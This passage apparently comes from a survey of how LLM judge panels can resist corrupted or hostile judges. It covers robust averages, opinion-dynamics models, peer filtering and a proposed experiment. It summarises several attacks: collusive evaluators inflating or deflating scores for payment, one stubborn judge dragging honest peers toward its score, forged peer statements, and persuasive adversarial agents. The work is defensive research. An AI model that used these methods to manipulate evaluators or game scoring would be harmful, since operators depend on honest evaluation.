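Robust averages are also useful when strangers run the judges. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a network in which some computers answer questions with a language model and others score the answers. The combined score determines how much the owner of the answering computer earns, so the owner has a motive to run other computers that give dishonest scores.

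The five evaluators were small models that measure how similar an answer is to a reference text, so they are much simpler than an LLM judge with a rubric. They scored 2,000 answers and summaries from five small language models. Tian and colleagues compared the results with a measure of word overlap between each output and the same reference. The table gives the correlation with that measure when no one was attacking the network.

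| Score | All outputs | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned evaluator | −0.487 | −0.635 | 0.071 |
| Mean of all five | 0.581 | 0.742 | 0.514 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.725 | 0.844 | 0.545 |
| Median | 0.748 | 0.865 | 0.542 |
| Best single evaluator | 0.754 | 0.877 | 0.576 |

The median beat the mean largely because one evaluator tended to give better answers lower scores. On summaries, where that evaluator was merely uninformative, the median's lead was only 0.028. The evaluator was faulty rather than hostile, and anyone with a few labelled answers could have found and removed it. Without labels, the median came close to the best single evaluator but didn't beat it, much like the majority votes of Kohli's judges.

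Tian and colleagues then simulated attacks in which malicious evaluators raised scores, lowered them or made them erratic. The network drew three of the five evaluators in each round. The reported results are for four malicious evaluators out of five, so every draw included at least two of them. When the malicious evaluators lowered scores, average payments fell by 57.2% under the median and 52.1% under the mean. When they raised scores, payments rose by 44.9% and 39.3% respectively. The median did worse because it takes its value from the malicious majority, while the mean also counts any honest score. The trimmed mean gave the same figures as the median because dropping the highest and lowest of three scores leaves only the middle one.

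The median looked better than the mean when scores were erratic, with the average payment changing by 0.5% to 0.8% rather than 1.1% to 2.2%. But average payment is a poor measure of this kind of damage, because errors in both directions can cancel across thousands of rounds even if every individual payment is wrong.

The network also had a rule for learning which evaluators to trust. After each round, it multiplied an evaluator's weight by

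$$1+\lambda(0.5-d),$$

where $d$ is the distance between its score and the combined score as a fraction of the ten-point scale, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of learning. An evaluator loses trust only if it is more than five points away. Even the misaligned evaluator was typically about two points away, so it gained trust along with the others. As Tian and colleagues point out, the weights can all drift to their upper limit, and the rule then becomes the plain mean. In the attack tests, its results matched the mean's to within 0.1 percentage points.

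### Eight honest evaluators and seven Byzantine ones

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, by Jo and Park, uses capable LLM judges and a more hostile opponent. In its system, DecentLLMs, several models answer a question, and evaluators score every answer on five criteria worth 20 points each. The system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' scores for each answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

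The robustness test used one question and ten answers, nine from honest models and one from a Byzantine accomplice. The eight honest evaluators were models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Jo and Park added up to seven Byzantine evaluators, each of which gave the accomplice full marks and everyone else zero. The system returned a correct answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators, but returned the accomplice's answer with seven.

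In the published scores, the honest evaluators gave the winning answer a total of 710 points and the accomplice's answer 181. Each Byzantine evaluator adds 100 points to the accomplice's total and none to the winner's. The plain mean would therefore have chosen the right answer with five Byzantine evaluators, by 710 to 681, and failed with six. In this example, the geometric median tolerated one more Byzantine evaluator than the mean.

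The failure at seven is more surprising, because eight of the fifteen judges were still honest. Jo and Park treat seven as beyond the method's tolerance, although the limit they quote for the geometric median, $\lfloor (n-1)/2\rfloor$, is exactly seven when $n=15$. The breakdown point guarantees only that a minority can't push the result arbitrarily far, and on a scale with fixed ends a smaller push can be enough to change the winner. By Minsker's formula, with seven corrupted judges in fifteen, the geometric median can lie about twice as far from the truth as the honest judges do. Seven identical sets of scores also pull the result in the same direction, while eight honest judges who disagree partly cancel one another out.

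The ordinary median of the total scores would still have selected a correct answer. With seven Byzantine evaluators, the accomplice's answer has a median of 39, the highest score that any honest evaluator gave it. Two honest answers, both correct, tie for the highest median at 66, the lowest score that any honest evaluator gave them.

A test on one question can't show which rule is better in general. The accomplice's answer was also easy to spot. It contained advertisements and altered numbers, and no honest evaluator gave it more than 39 out of 100. An accomplice with a plausible wrong answer would start much closer to the winner and need fewer corrupted evaluators. Even in this easy case, some honest answers fell below the accomplice's once there were three Byzantine evaluators. As Jo and Park note, a ranking's robustness depends partly on how clearly the honest judges separate good answers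 from bad ones.

### Estimating how a rater fails

A median ignores how each judge voted on earlier items. When a panel judges many items, an aggregation method can instead estimate how each rater behaves and interpret its verdicts accordingly. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) does this for comparisons between two answers, where a human rater can prefer A, prefer B or call a tie. Like Dawid-Skene, the method estimates a confusion matrix, or pattern of errors, for each rater, and it updates these estimates as new items arrive.

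In one synthetic test, an adversarial rater always gave the same label. The method attributed this to the rater, and its estimates of how ambiguous the items were did not change. This is because, when a rater is equally likely to say "A" whether A is better, B is better or they are tied, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of all three by the same number, so the label has no effect on the verdict.

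An adversary that always gives the same label is about the easiest to neutralize, because a constant label carries no information. The method assumes that each rater behaves the same way throughout, and its starting assumptions lean towards raters being right most of the time. It estimates full error patterns only for human raters. For an LLM judge, it models only a preference for the first or second position, so the test doesn't cover a hostile LLM judge.

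A test on real data shows that faulty raters are hard to identify. Zhang and colleagues predicted the withheld labels that three experts and five crowdworkers had given to news summaries. Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to the human labels raised accuracy from 43.7% to 65.3% for the experts but lowered it from 68.9% to 42.3% for the crowdworkers. The two groups disagreed about quality, and the inferred verdict followed the view with more weight. Without a trusted reference, a calculation meant to detect faulty raters can also discount a group because it is outnumbered.

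### Answers that sway most judges at once

All these rules assume that only a minority of the judges go wrong. An answer written to exploit the judges' weaknesses can sway most of an honest panel, and a robust average can then do worse than the mean.

Suppose a misleading answer deserves a 4, but four of five judges give it 8, 9, 9 and 9, and only the fifth gives it 4. The mean is 7.8, while the median is 9, which is further from the truth because the median ignores the outlier, here the only correct score. The trust rule in Tian and colleagues' network raises a judge's weight for agreement and lowers it for large deviations, so it would also favour the four misled judges, and the network would pay them more.

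A larger panel helps only if each judge is more likely than not to judge a manipulative answer correctly, as in Condorcet's theorem. Judges with the same weakness also tend to fail on the same answers.

Robustness matters because single judges can still be misled. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that LLM judges are vulnerable to a range of adversarial attacks, and that their robustness depends heavily on the model and the prompt template.

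## Revising scores when some peers are adversarial

Taking the median limits a hostile judge's influence as long as the judges score independently. If they revise after reading one another's scores, the hostile judge can also shift the honest judges' scores before the panel takes the median. Two models of how people influence one another show how large that shift can become.

### One fixed score among five

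The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the simpler model in 1974. Each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions. If $s_i(t)$ is judge $i$'s score after $t$ rounds, its next score is

$$s_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j(t),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that judge $i$ gives judge $j$. A judge's weights add up to 1 and can include a weight on its own score. A judge that puts all its weight on itself never moves.

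Suppose four honest judges give an answer 6, 7, 7 and 8, and a Byzantine judge gives it 1 in every round. If the honest judges adopt the panel's mean each time, they all move to 5.8, then to 4.84, then to 4.07. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, so they are at about 1.6 after ten rounds and eventually converge on 1. Giving the Byzantine judge less weight would only slow the drift. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) explains that one agent that never changes its opinion eventually wins over every agent that keeps no attachment to its first opinion, even if the others give it little weight.

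Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added that attachment in a model from 1990:

$$s_i(t+1)=\gamma\,s_i(0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j(t).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight a judge keeps on its first score. At $\gamma=0$ this is the DeGroot model, and at $\gamma=1$ the judge ignores its peers. If the honest judges in the example use $\gamma=0.5$, their scores settle at 5.5, 6, 6 and 6.5, with a mean of 6.0. The Byzantine judge still lowers these scores, but it can't bring them all the way down to its own.

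Honest judges could instead use the trimmed mean during revision, dropping the highest and lowest of the five scores before averaging. Their scores would then move to 6.67 in the first round and stay there.

| How honest judges revise | Their mean after one round | After three rounds | In the long run | Panel's median in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Adopt the panel's mean | 5.8 | 4.07 | 1 | 1 |
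| Half the weight on the first score | 6.4 | 6.06 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Drop the highest and lowest, then average | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

The timing of the median therefore matters. If the panel takes the median before revision, the result is 7. After one round of plain averaging, four judges give 5.8 and the hostile judge still gives 1, so the median is 5.8. The panel can't tell from these revised scores that the honest judges started around 7, and a robust rule applied at this stage preserves a consensus that the hostile judge has already lowered.

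With two judges fixed at 1, trimming fails as it does without revision, and each further round makes the failure worse. The honest judges start at 6, 7 and 8. All three move to 4.67 after the first round, 3.44 after the second and 2.63 after the third, and they again end at 1.

These models can't distinguish a hostile judge from an honest one who is right. If the fifth judge gave a 1 because it alone noticed a serious error, the arithmetic would be the same, but its refusal to change its score would bring the panel to the correct score. To distinguish the two cases, the judges have to examine one another's reasons or reread the answer.

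### How revision multiplies one judge's influence

Abedini and colleagues measure an attacker's influence by its share of the panel's final mean, meaning how far that mean moves when the attacker's score changes by one point. Without revision, one judge in five has a share of 20%. If every judge reads every other, the share after revision is

$$r=\frac1N+\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{w\,\psi}{1-\psi(1-w)},$$

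where $N$ is the number of judges, $w$ is the attacker's weight in the average that honest judges use, and $\psi$ is how much weight they put on that average instead of on their own first score. In the example with $\gamma=0.5$, $N=5$, $w=1/5$ and $\psi=1/2$, which gives $r=1/3$. Revision raises the hostile judge's share from 20% to 33%, and the panel's mean falls from 5.8 to 5.0. At $\psi=0.8$, the share is 56%, more than that of the other four judges combined.

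Honest judges can also revise slowly by keeping part of their current score in each round. In Abedini and colleagues' model, this reduces $\psi$ only if the judges also have some attachment to their first scores. Without that attachment ($\gamma=0$), $\psi$ equals 1 however slowly they revise, and slow revision only delays the hostile judge's win.

The layout of the discussion also affects the attacker's share. In a star network, one central judge exchanges scores with all the others, who can't see one another's scores. In the example, an attacker at the centre of a five-judge star has a 60% share, because the honest judges receive scores from nobody else. An attacker at the edge has a 28% share, because the central judge dilutes the attacker's score with those of three honest judges before passing anything on. A panel in which a moderator relays every message has the same layout, so a corrupted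 moderator would be worse than a corrupted member.

As with plain averaging, adding judges doesn't make a panel safer if the proportion of hostile judges stays the same. If one in five judges in a fully connected panel is hostile, the hostile judges together have one-third of the influence, whatever the panel's size.

Holding more firmly to first scores would protect the panel but make revision less useful. An honest judge who ignores a hostile peer will also ignore a correct peer who found the false claim about January in the quiz answer on Norwegian winters. Abedini and colleagues propose lowering trust in particular agents as the discussion gives reason to suspect them, and report that this limits manipulation while preserving cooperation. The method depends on identifying the right agent to distrust, which is difficult when a lone dissenter might be either hostile or correct.

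### Do language models average their opinions?

These calculations apply to language models only if the models revise in roughly this way. The experiments that tested this used agents that answered questions or argued for positions, not judges that scored other models' output, so any conclusion about judge panels is an inference.

Abedini and colleagues report that the Friedkin–Johnsen model closely matches the behaviour of language-model agents across several model families and tasks, in both star and fully connected networks. Two other papers from 2026 report a poorer fit.

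In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms. Each copy gave probabilities to the five diseases it considered most likely, then revised them five times, each time after reading one neighbour's latest answer. They tested three models and ran each of ten cases three times, for 30 discussions per model.

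In both classical models, agents revise their probabilities by averaging, so no agent's probability for a disease should ever leave the range of the group's opening probabilities. But in one discussion among copies of Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the correct diagnosis rose from 60% to 93%, which was higher than any agent's opening probability.

Pokharel and Dantu explain such cases by adding a "hidden anchor", a fixed opinion $b_i$ that continues to attract the agent whatever its neighbour thinks and wherever the agent started. If $j$ is the neighbour that agent $i$ reads, its probabilities $x_i$ change according to

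$$x_i(t+1)=x_i(t)+\alpha\,[x_j(t)-x_i(t)]+\beta_i\,[b_i-x_i(t)].$$

The first bracket is the neighbour's pull and the second is the anchor's. This model and the two classical ones were fitted to some runs, then used to predict the round-to-round changes in another run of the same case. The table shows $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the average change.

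| Agents | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Runs that left the opening range by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 77% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 27% |

The classical models predicted very little for any of the three, and the anchor helped only with Llama. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result comes from one model.

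Leaving the opening range is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because random variation can cause it. Each run has three opening probabilities and fifteen later ones. If all eighteen were independent draws from the same distribution, the highest would come after the opening round 83% of the time. All three models exceeded the range by at least two points in about 75% of runs, which is no more than chance would produce. Llama's larger jumps are harder to attribute to chance, but they didn't make it more accurate. Its final diagnosis was right in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the others.

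In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups of 30 agents that posted messages about climate change, vaccines or gun control. Each agent started with an assigned stance, from complete disagreement to complete agreement. The models were Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted the group's opinions no better than the DeGroot model, and the fitted weight on an agent's starting stance never exceeded 0.04. Adding a pull towards one opinion shared by all the agents, with a weight of 0.17 to 0.37, reduced the error in the group's predicted average opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama and by 56% to 66% for Qwen. On some topics, a version with this pull and no peer influence predicted best.

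Probine and colleagues caution that the shared pull may partly reflect their prompts or how they measured stances. But it could also explain why the Friedkin–Johnsen model appears to fit in one study and fail in another. Probine's agents were assigned starting stances, which they apparently abandoned for the view they would have given without an assignment. Abedini and colleagues define an agent's first opinion as its own prior, which can already include that view. A judge that forms its first score by reading the answer is closer to Abedini's agents, whereas a judge with an assigned role, like the strict and lenient judges of Song and colleagues, is closer to Probine's.

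Pulling judges towards a shared opinion would protect a panel from a hostile judge only to the extent that the opinion is correct. Suppose the honest judges in the example put half their weight on a common view $c$ of the answer instead of on their first scores, so that they settle at $(5c+1)/6$. If the common view is 7, they end at 6.0, as before. If they all underrate answers of this kind and the common view is 4, they end at 3.5, even though their first scores averaged 7. The hostile judge causes only half a point of that 3.5-point drop, and the shared bias causes the rest.

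### Filtering peers by the quality of their answers

Trimming removes scores for being extreme. A method that inspects what each peer has written might instead remove answers for being wrong, and so keep a correct dissenter. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, propose such a method, called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC). It works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question alone, then sends its answer to its neighbours.
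2. Each agent solves the problem again and rates every answer it has received, as well as its own, from 0 (clearly wrong) to 1 (clearly right).
3. It looks at the neighbours it rated below itself and discards the lowest-rated of them, up to a fixed number $F$.
4. It reads the remaining answers with the ratings it gave them, then revises or keeps its own.
5. The agents send out their new answers and repeat the process, six times in the main experiments.

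The agent that receives an answer assigns the rating, so an adversary gains nothing by claiming to be certain. This is the main difference from CP-WBFT, an earlier method that gives more weight to agents that report high confidence.

Discarding neighbours could cut off part of the network, so Lee and colleagues require enough connections to prevent this. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside its group. This rules out two isolated groups that could each settle on a different answer. SAC needs an $(F+1)$-robust network in which no reliable agent has more than $F$ unreliable neighbours. Every agent then still has a neighbour to read after filtering, and at least one agent's answers can reach all the others, directly or through other agents.

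When every agent reads every other agent, a network of $n$ agents is $\lceil n/2\rceil$-robust. The condition therefore allows one unreliable agent out of three, two out of five and three out of seven, the same numbers that a median tolerates.

Lee and colleagues also argue that, after filtering, no agent retains an answer that it rates below the lowest-rated answer from a reliable agent. This can fail when an agent gives its own answer a low rating, because SAC discards only neighbours whose answers the agent rates below its own. Suppose a weak agent rates its own answer 0.2, an adversary's 0.3 and every reliable agent's 0.9. No neighbour's answer is rated below 0.2, so the agent discards none of them and keeps the adversary's answer. The instruction to prefer highly rated answers may still stop the agent from adopting it.

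### What Self-Anchored Consensus preserved

The main experiments used four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary. The weak agents followed the rules but made more mistakes. With $F=3$, the filter could discard both weak agents and the adversary.

The strong and weak models were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo for 30 mathematics problems, GPT-5 and GPT-4o for 30 commonsense questions, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B for five larger tests of science, reading and everyday reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before communication and after six rounds, in networks where every agent read all the others. The last column shows the strong agents' accuracy under CP-WBFT, where the adversary always claimed full confidence.

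| Test | Strong agents, SAC | Weak agents, SAC | Strong agents, CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83 → 84 | 28 → 40 | 84 → 37 |
| Commonsense | 83 → 82 | 77 → 80 | 85 → 17 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51 → 64 | 50 → 51 | 51 → 32 |
| HellaSwag | 30 → 34 | 30 → 31 | 30 → 22 |
| BoolQ | 61 → 61 | 57 → 55 | 60 → 60 |
| OpenBookQA | 42 → 44 | 38 → 37 | 42 → 26 |
| RTE | 79 → 79 | 75 → 75 | 79 → 51 |

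The clearest result is the failure of CP-WBFT. One adversary among seven agents eliminated most of the strong agents' accuracy on both GPT tests, and the full drop occurred within a single round. On many of these questions, most agents started with the correct answer, but the confidence weights let one agent overrule the majority, as ReConcile's weights could in a vote.

SAC's strong agents mostly kept their accuracy. Their changes on the two small tests could easily be noise, since the standard error with 30 questions is about 7 points. The weak agents' 12-point gain in mathematics is larger, and they gained 17 and 20 points in two sparser networks. But the weak Qwen agents barely improved on any of the five larger tests, so SAC doesn't reliably improve weaker agents.

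The commonsense results also depend on when the exchange stops. The GPT-5 agents fell from 83% to 67% after the first round of SAC, rose to 80% after the second, were at 70% after the fifth, and were back near their starting level after the sixth. Lee and colleagues describe the results as stable after the early rounds, which fits the mathematics test much better than the commonsense test.

Every run included at least one adversary, so the experiments don't measure how accurate SAC would have been without one. In one mathematics test, Lee and colleagues kept the four strong agents and replaced weak ones with adversaries, up to three in total. The majority answer among the honest agents was right 83% to 97% of the time, and this accuracy did not fall steadily as the number of adversaries rose. However, each added adversary replaced a weak honest agent, which should have made the honest vote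 more accurate.

The exchange's benefit is less certain than its safety. In the fully connected networks, the honest agents' majority answer after six rounds was right on 83.3% of questions in both GPT tests, the same as the average strong agent's accuracy before any communication. A sparser network reached 96.7% in mathematics (29 of 30 problems). Lee and colleagues report the majority answer only after the exchange, so it's unclear whether a simple vote on the opening answers would have done as well. That vote takes 7 model calls, while SAC in a fully connected network takes nearly 300, because each of the six honest agents rates seven answers and revises once in every round.

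The adversary was also easy to recognize because it gave answers to unrelated questions, which an agent that checks the mathematics should notice at once. Plausible wrong answers would be a much harder test, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their filter doesn't address an adversary whose answers look correct to the agents rating them.

### Applying the filter to judges

A judge panel could adopt the same procedure, with each judge rating its peers' verdicts and ignoring the lowest-rated ones. But rating an answer is already a form of judging, so SAC works only as well as its agents judge. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where an agent that got a problem wrong can sometimes still recognize a correct solution. On an essay, a judge that gave a 6 has no comparable way to check a peer's score of 3. It may rate verdicts lower the further they are from its own, and so ignore the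 peers that disagree with it most.

In that case, SAC would protect honest judges from a hostile one much as a high $\gamma$ does, by making their scores hard to change. It would also preserve a shared mistake, since judges who all missed an error may rate the one correct verdict lowest and drop it. The filter is more likely to help when a peer's verdict includes something the judge can verify, such as a quotation from the answer or a fact it can look up.

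### When one model reads all the others

An attacker has a simpler target when one model reads all the contributions and writes the final result. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested a mixture of models, in which models combine drafts written by other models. A single deceptive agent lowered the mixture's win rate against a reference model from 49.2% to 37.9% on the AlpacaEval benchmark. That agent helped write the answers rather than judge them, but a meta-judge that relies on other judges' explanations could be misled in a similar way.

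*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) examined which features of the opposing peers matter. One agent read the answers and reasons of five peers, in random order, then chose its own answer. Some peers were adversaries that argued for a particular wrong answer. The questions tested academic knowledge, social bias and the choice of software tools. The deciding agents included Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

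Most of the models coped with one or two adversaries among the five peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. Gemma 3 12B fell below 10% when all five peers were adversaries. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, lost accuracy with even one adversary. A reasoning model in the deciding role showed a similar weakness.

Ko and colleagues compare following the majority to human conformity, but it isn't necessarily irrational. An agent with no reason to suspect its peers should treat their five separate answers as evidence, and a three-to-two split favors the three. It is more troubling that the deciding agent, which could also work out the answer itself, failed at about the same point as a majority vote among its peers. Reading their reasons gave it little extra protection against an adversarial majority.

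More capable adversaries did more damage. With three adversarial peers, Qwen2.5 7B was less accurate when those peers ran on Qwen2.5 14B than when they were copies of itself. The 14B model resisted 7B adversaries better than it resisted copies of itself. On several tasks, Qwen2.5 14B also misled other Qwen agents more than GPT-4o did. Ko and colleagues suggest that agents find arguments from a similar model more persuasive. If judges behave the same way, a panel built from one model family would be more easily misled by an adversary from that family, in addition to sharing errors.

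A single adversary could also do more harm by writing a longer argument. When the argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the questions about social bias fell by 3 to 4 points. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about 10 points on the questions whose text settled the answer, but hardly at all on the ambiguous ones, where the right response was that the text gave too little information. Appeals to logic, expertise or emotion lowered the 14B model's accuracy by up to 7 points on the ambiguous questions but had no effect on the others. They had little effect on the 7B model.

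The larger model's greater ability therefore didn't make it safer in every respect, since it followed arguments well enough for a good false one to influence it. Guerra and colleagues' judges reacted in opposite directions to the same simulated peers, so such effects vary between models and may not carry over from answering to judging. A panel can easily cap the length of the explanations that judges exchange, or avoid peer influence altogether by voting on the judges' first verdicts.

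## Testing accuracy and robustness in one experiment

Letting judges revise their verdicts before the panel votes may improve accuracy, but it also exposes honest judges to hostile ones. Deciding whether to allow revision requires weighing the possible gain against this risk, but most studies measured only one of the two, each on its own models and items. A single experiment can measure both by jointly varying whether the judges revise, how the panel combines their scores, and how many judges are corrupted.

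### The crossed design

Take seven judges and 1,000 pairs of answers that human graders have scored from 1 to 10. Each judge scores both answers on the same scale, and the panel picks the answer with the higher combined score. The judges have to give numbers because, with yes-or-no verdicts, the median and the rounded mean are both just the majority vote. The experiment then runs as follows:

1. Every judge scores all the answers alone.
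2. Every judge scores them alone again, as many times as a revising judge would. The average of these runs is its independent score.
3. Starting from their first scores, the judges revise for two rounds, reading one another's scores and reasons.
4. The researchers replace one, two and then three judges with corrupted ones, and repeat the revision each time. In the independent panel, they only need to replace those judges' scores.
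5. They combine every set of scores twice, by the mean and by the median.

Crossing two kinds of panel with two rules and four levels of corruption gives 16 cells. With seven judges, a median can tolerate at most three corrupted ones. The experiment should replace the same judges in both kinds of panel, because losing the best judge harms a panel more than losing the worst. Carro and colleagues matched their panels in a similar way. For each debate, the panel with a true-belief majority and the one with a false-belief majority differed in one judge's belief, and every judge kept its place in the transcript.

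Step 2 keeps the number of model calls equal. Self-Anchored Consensus, the filtering method of Lee and colleagues, uses 91 calls per question with seven agents and six rounds, even if each agent rates all its peers in one prompt. A fair independent panel would therefore run each agent 13 times, plus slightly more to account for the longer prompts in revision.

Step 2 also separates the effect of reading peers from the effect of being asked again. The second effect can be large. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026), six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from 2024, labelled content as safe or unsafe, first alone and then after a message from six simulated peers. The panel's majority vote wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless items when the judges worked alone, 43.0% when the peers abstained, and 100% when the peers gave the wrong label.

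So about 21 of the 78 points had nothing to do with the false label. Comparing only the first and last figures would have attributed all 78 to it. The control still showed each judge six silent peers, so it doesn't show whether scoring a second time or the peers' presence caused the extra false alarms. Having the judges score a second time in private would separate the two effects.

### What each comparison identifies

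| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Independent panel against the best single judge, no corruption | What combining judges adds |
| Revising against independent panel, no corruption | What revision adds among honest judges |
| Median against mean, no corruption | The price of a robust rule |
| Median against mean, with corruption | The protection it buys |
| Loss from corruption when revising against loss when independent | Whether revision makes corruption more damaging |

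The last comparison is an interaction, and only a crossed experiment can estimate it. Let $A_I(c)$ be the accuracy of the independent panel when a share $c$ of its judges is corrupted, and $A_R(c)$ that of the revising panel under the same rule. The extra loss from revision is

$$X(c)=\left[A_R(0)-A_R(c)\right]-\left[A_I(0)-A_I(c)\right].$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose revision raises accuracy from 80% to 82% when all the judges are honest. With two corrupted judges, accuracy falls to 76% for the independent panel and 70% for the revising panel, so $X$ is $12-4=8$ points. Someone who tested only honest judges would favor revision, and someone who corrupted only independent judges would conclude that the panel is fairly safe. Both would miss that accuracy is lowest when judges revise and some are corrupted.

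Computing $X$ once for the mean and once for the median shows whether a robust rule contains the extra damage.

An interaction needs more data than a simple comparison. With 1,000 items and accuracy near 75%, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. $X$ combines four accuracies, so its standard error would be about 2.7 points if they were independent, and somewhat less when all the cells share the same items. With 30 items, the size of Lee and colleagues' commonsense test, the standard error of $X$ under independence would be about 16 points.

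### Four measures

The experiment should report accuracy without corruption, $A(0)$; accuracy at each level of corruption, $A(c)$; the loss between them, $A(0)-A(c)$; and the movement of the honest judges' own scores. If an honest judge's score for an answer goes from $s$ to $s'$ and the human score is $q$, its movement is

$$m=|s'-q|-|s-q|,$$

which is positive when the judge has moved away from the human score. Honest judges also move when all their peers are honest, so the effect of corruption is the average $m$ with corrupted judges minus the average without them.

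The panel's accuracy can hide this movement. In Carro and colleagues' three-judge panels that didn't have to agree, deliberation barely changed average individual accuracy. But accuracy fell from 97.1% to 84.7% among judges with a true belief and rose from 3.9% to 15.3% among those with a false belief.

When judges give verdicts rather than scores, the equivalent is to count the verdicts that change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) does this for the panel's first majority verdict. It classes a correct majority as preserved or collapsed, and a wrong one as corrected or unrepaired.

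### Why agreement measures neither property

Agreement among judges needs no human scores, but it would be a poor fifth measure because it can rise while accuracy falls. For example, if honest judges keep averaging their scores with those of a judge that always gives a 1, they all end up at 1. Agreement also rose in Hu and Qu's experiment because more judges were wrong. The share of individual verdicts that wrongly called harmless items unsafe was 56.5% with silent peers and 87.5% with misleading ones.

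Agreement can also fall without any harm. If a corrupted judge on an independent panel gives absurd scores, agreement drops, but the median score may not change.

Consistency within a single judge has the same limitation. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found two, both in production use, that were highly consistent across repeated runs but strongly biased by the order of the answers. *JuryProbe* (2026) treats agreement within a panel as unreliable evidence when the judges tend to overlook the same false claims.

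The judges' first, independent verdicts can still flag items worth checking. Researchers should record these verdicts before the judges interact, because *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round of debate erases the disagreement needed for verification.

### Which method is best?

The numbers in this table are invented. "Corrupted" means that two of the seven judges are hostile. The last two columns give overall accuracy if 10% or 50% of items are corrupted.

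| Method | Clean | Corrupted | Loss | 10% of items | 50% of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 20 | 78.0 | 70.0 |
| B | 78 | 70 | 8 | 77.2 | 74.0 |
| C | 84 | 58 | 26 | 81.4 | 71.0 |

C is the most accurate without corruption and the least accurate with it. B is the reverse, and it also has the smallest loss. If corruption affects a fraction $p$ of items, B's overall accuracy is $78-8p$ and C's is $84-26p$. They are equal when

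$$78-8p=84-26p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\tfrac{6}{18}=\tfrac13.$$

B overtakes C once corruption affects more than a third of items. A is never the best choice. When corruption is rare, A beats B but not C. A beats C only when $p$ exceeds two thirds, and by then B is far ahead.

A third is a high threshold, and if corruption means an occasional parser fault, C is clearly preferable. The threshold falls if mistakes under attack do more harm. C makes 6 fewer mistakes than B per 100 clean items and 12 more per 100 corrupted ones. If a mistake on a corrupted item is $k$ times as harmful, B becomes better once $p$ exceeds $1/(1+2k)$, which is only 9% when $k=5$. An attacker who can choose which items to corrupt will also pick the ones that matter most, so accuracy under corruption is then a better guide than the average over all items.

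### Where the existing studies fit

Acharya and colleagues called it an open question whether panels whose judges interact fail in the same way as plain averaging. Two papers from August 2026, one by Hu and Qu and the other by Shu, test parts of this question. Shu (2026), *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, used seven models that can read images, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models chose the better of two responses about an image alone, after reading another judge's genuine statement about the image, or after reading a false statement attributed to another judge.

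Genuine statements raised accuracy by about one point, which could be chance. On the larger of two datasets, false statements overturned 35.4% of correct verdicts and lowered accuracy by 20.3 points. Shu then discarded any statement that contradicted the majority of the other judges' independent answers, which reduced the loss to 0.5 points. When the filter discards a statement, the judge returns to its solo verdict, so most of the protection comes from undoing the exchange. Since genuine statements added so little, never showing judges any statements would have worked about as well.

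The table places the main experiments in the design. "Honest" means that no judge or peer was corrupted.

| Study | Independent, honest | Independent, corrupted | Revising, honest | Revising, corrupted | Rules compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Yes | No | No | No | Majority and weighted votes |
| Hu and colleagues (seven copies debating) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Majority vote |
| Song and colleagues | Single judges | No | Yes | No | Mean |
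| Acharya and colleagues | Yes | 10–50% of scores | No | No | Mean and two medians |
| Tian and colleagues | Yes | 4 of 5 evaluators | No | No | Mean, trimmed mean, median |
| Jo and Park | One question | One question, up to 7 of 15 | No | No | Geometric median |
| Carro and colleagues | No | Misled judges | No | Misled judges | Majority, weighted vote, consensus |
| Guerra and colleagues | Single judges | No | Single judges, simulated peers | Single judges, simulated peers | None |
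| Lee and colleagues | Answering agents | No | No | 1–3 of 7 answering agents | Filter, confidence weights |
| Hu and Qu | Yes | No | Silent peers only | Six simulated peers | Majority vote |
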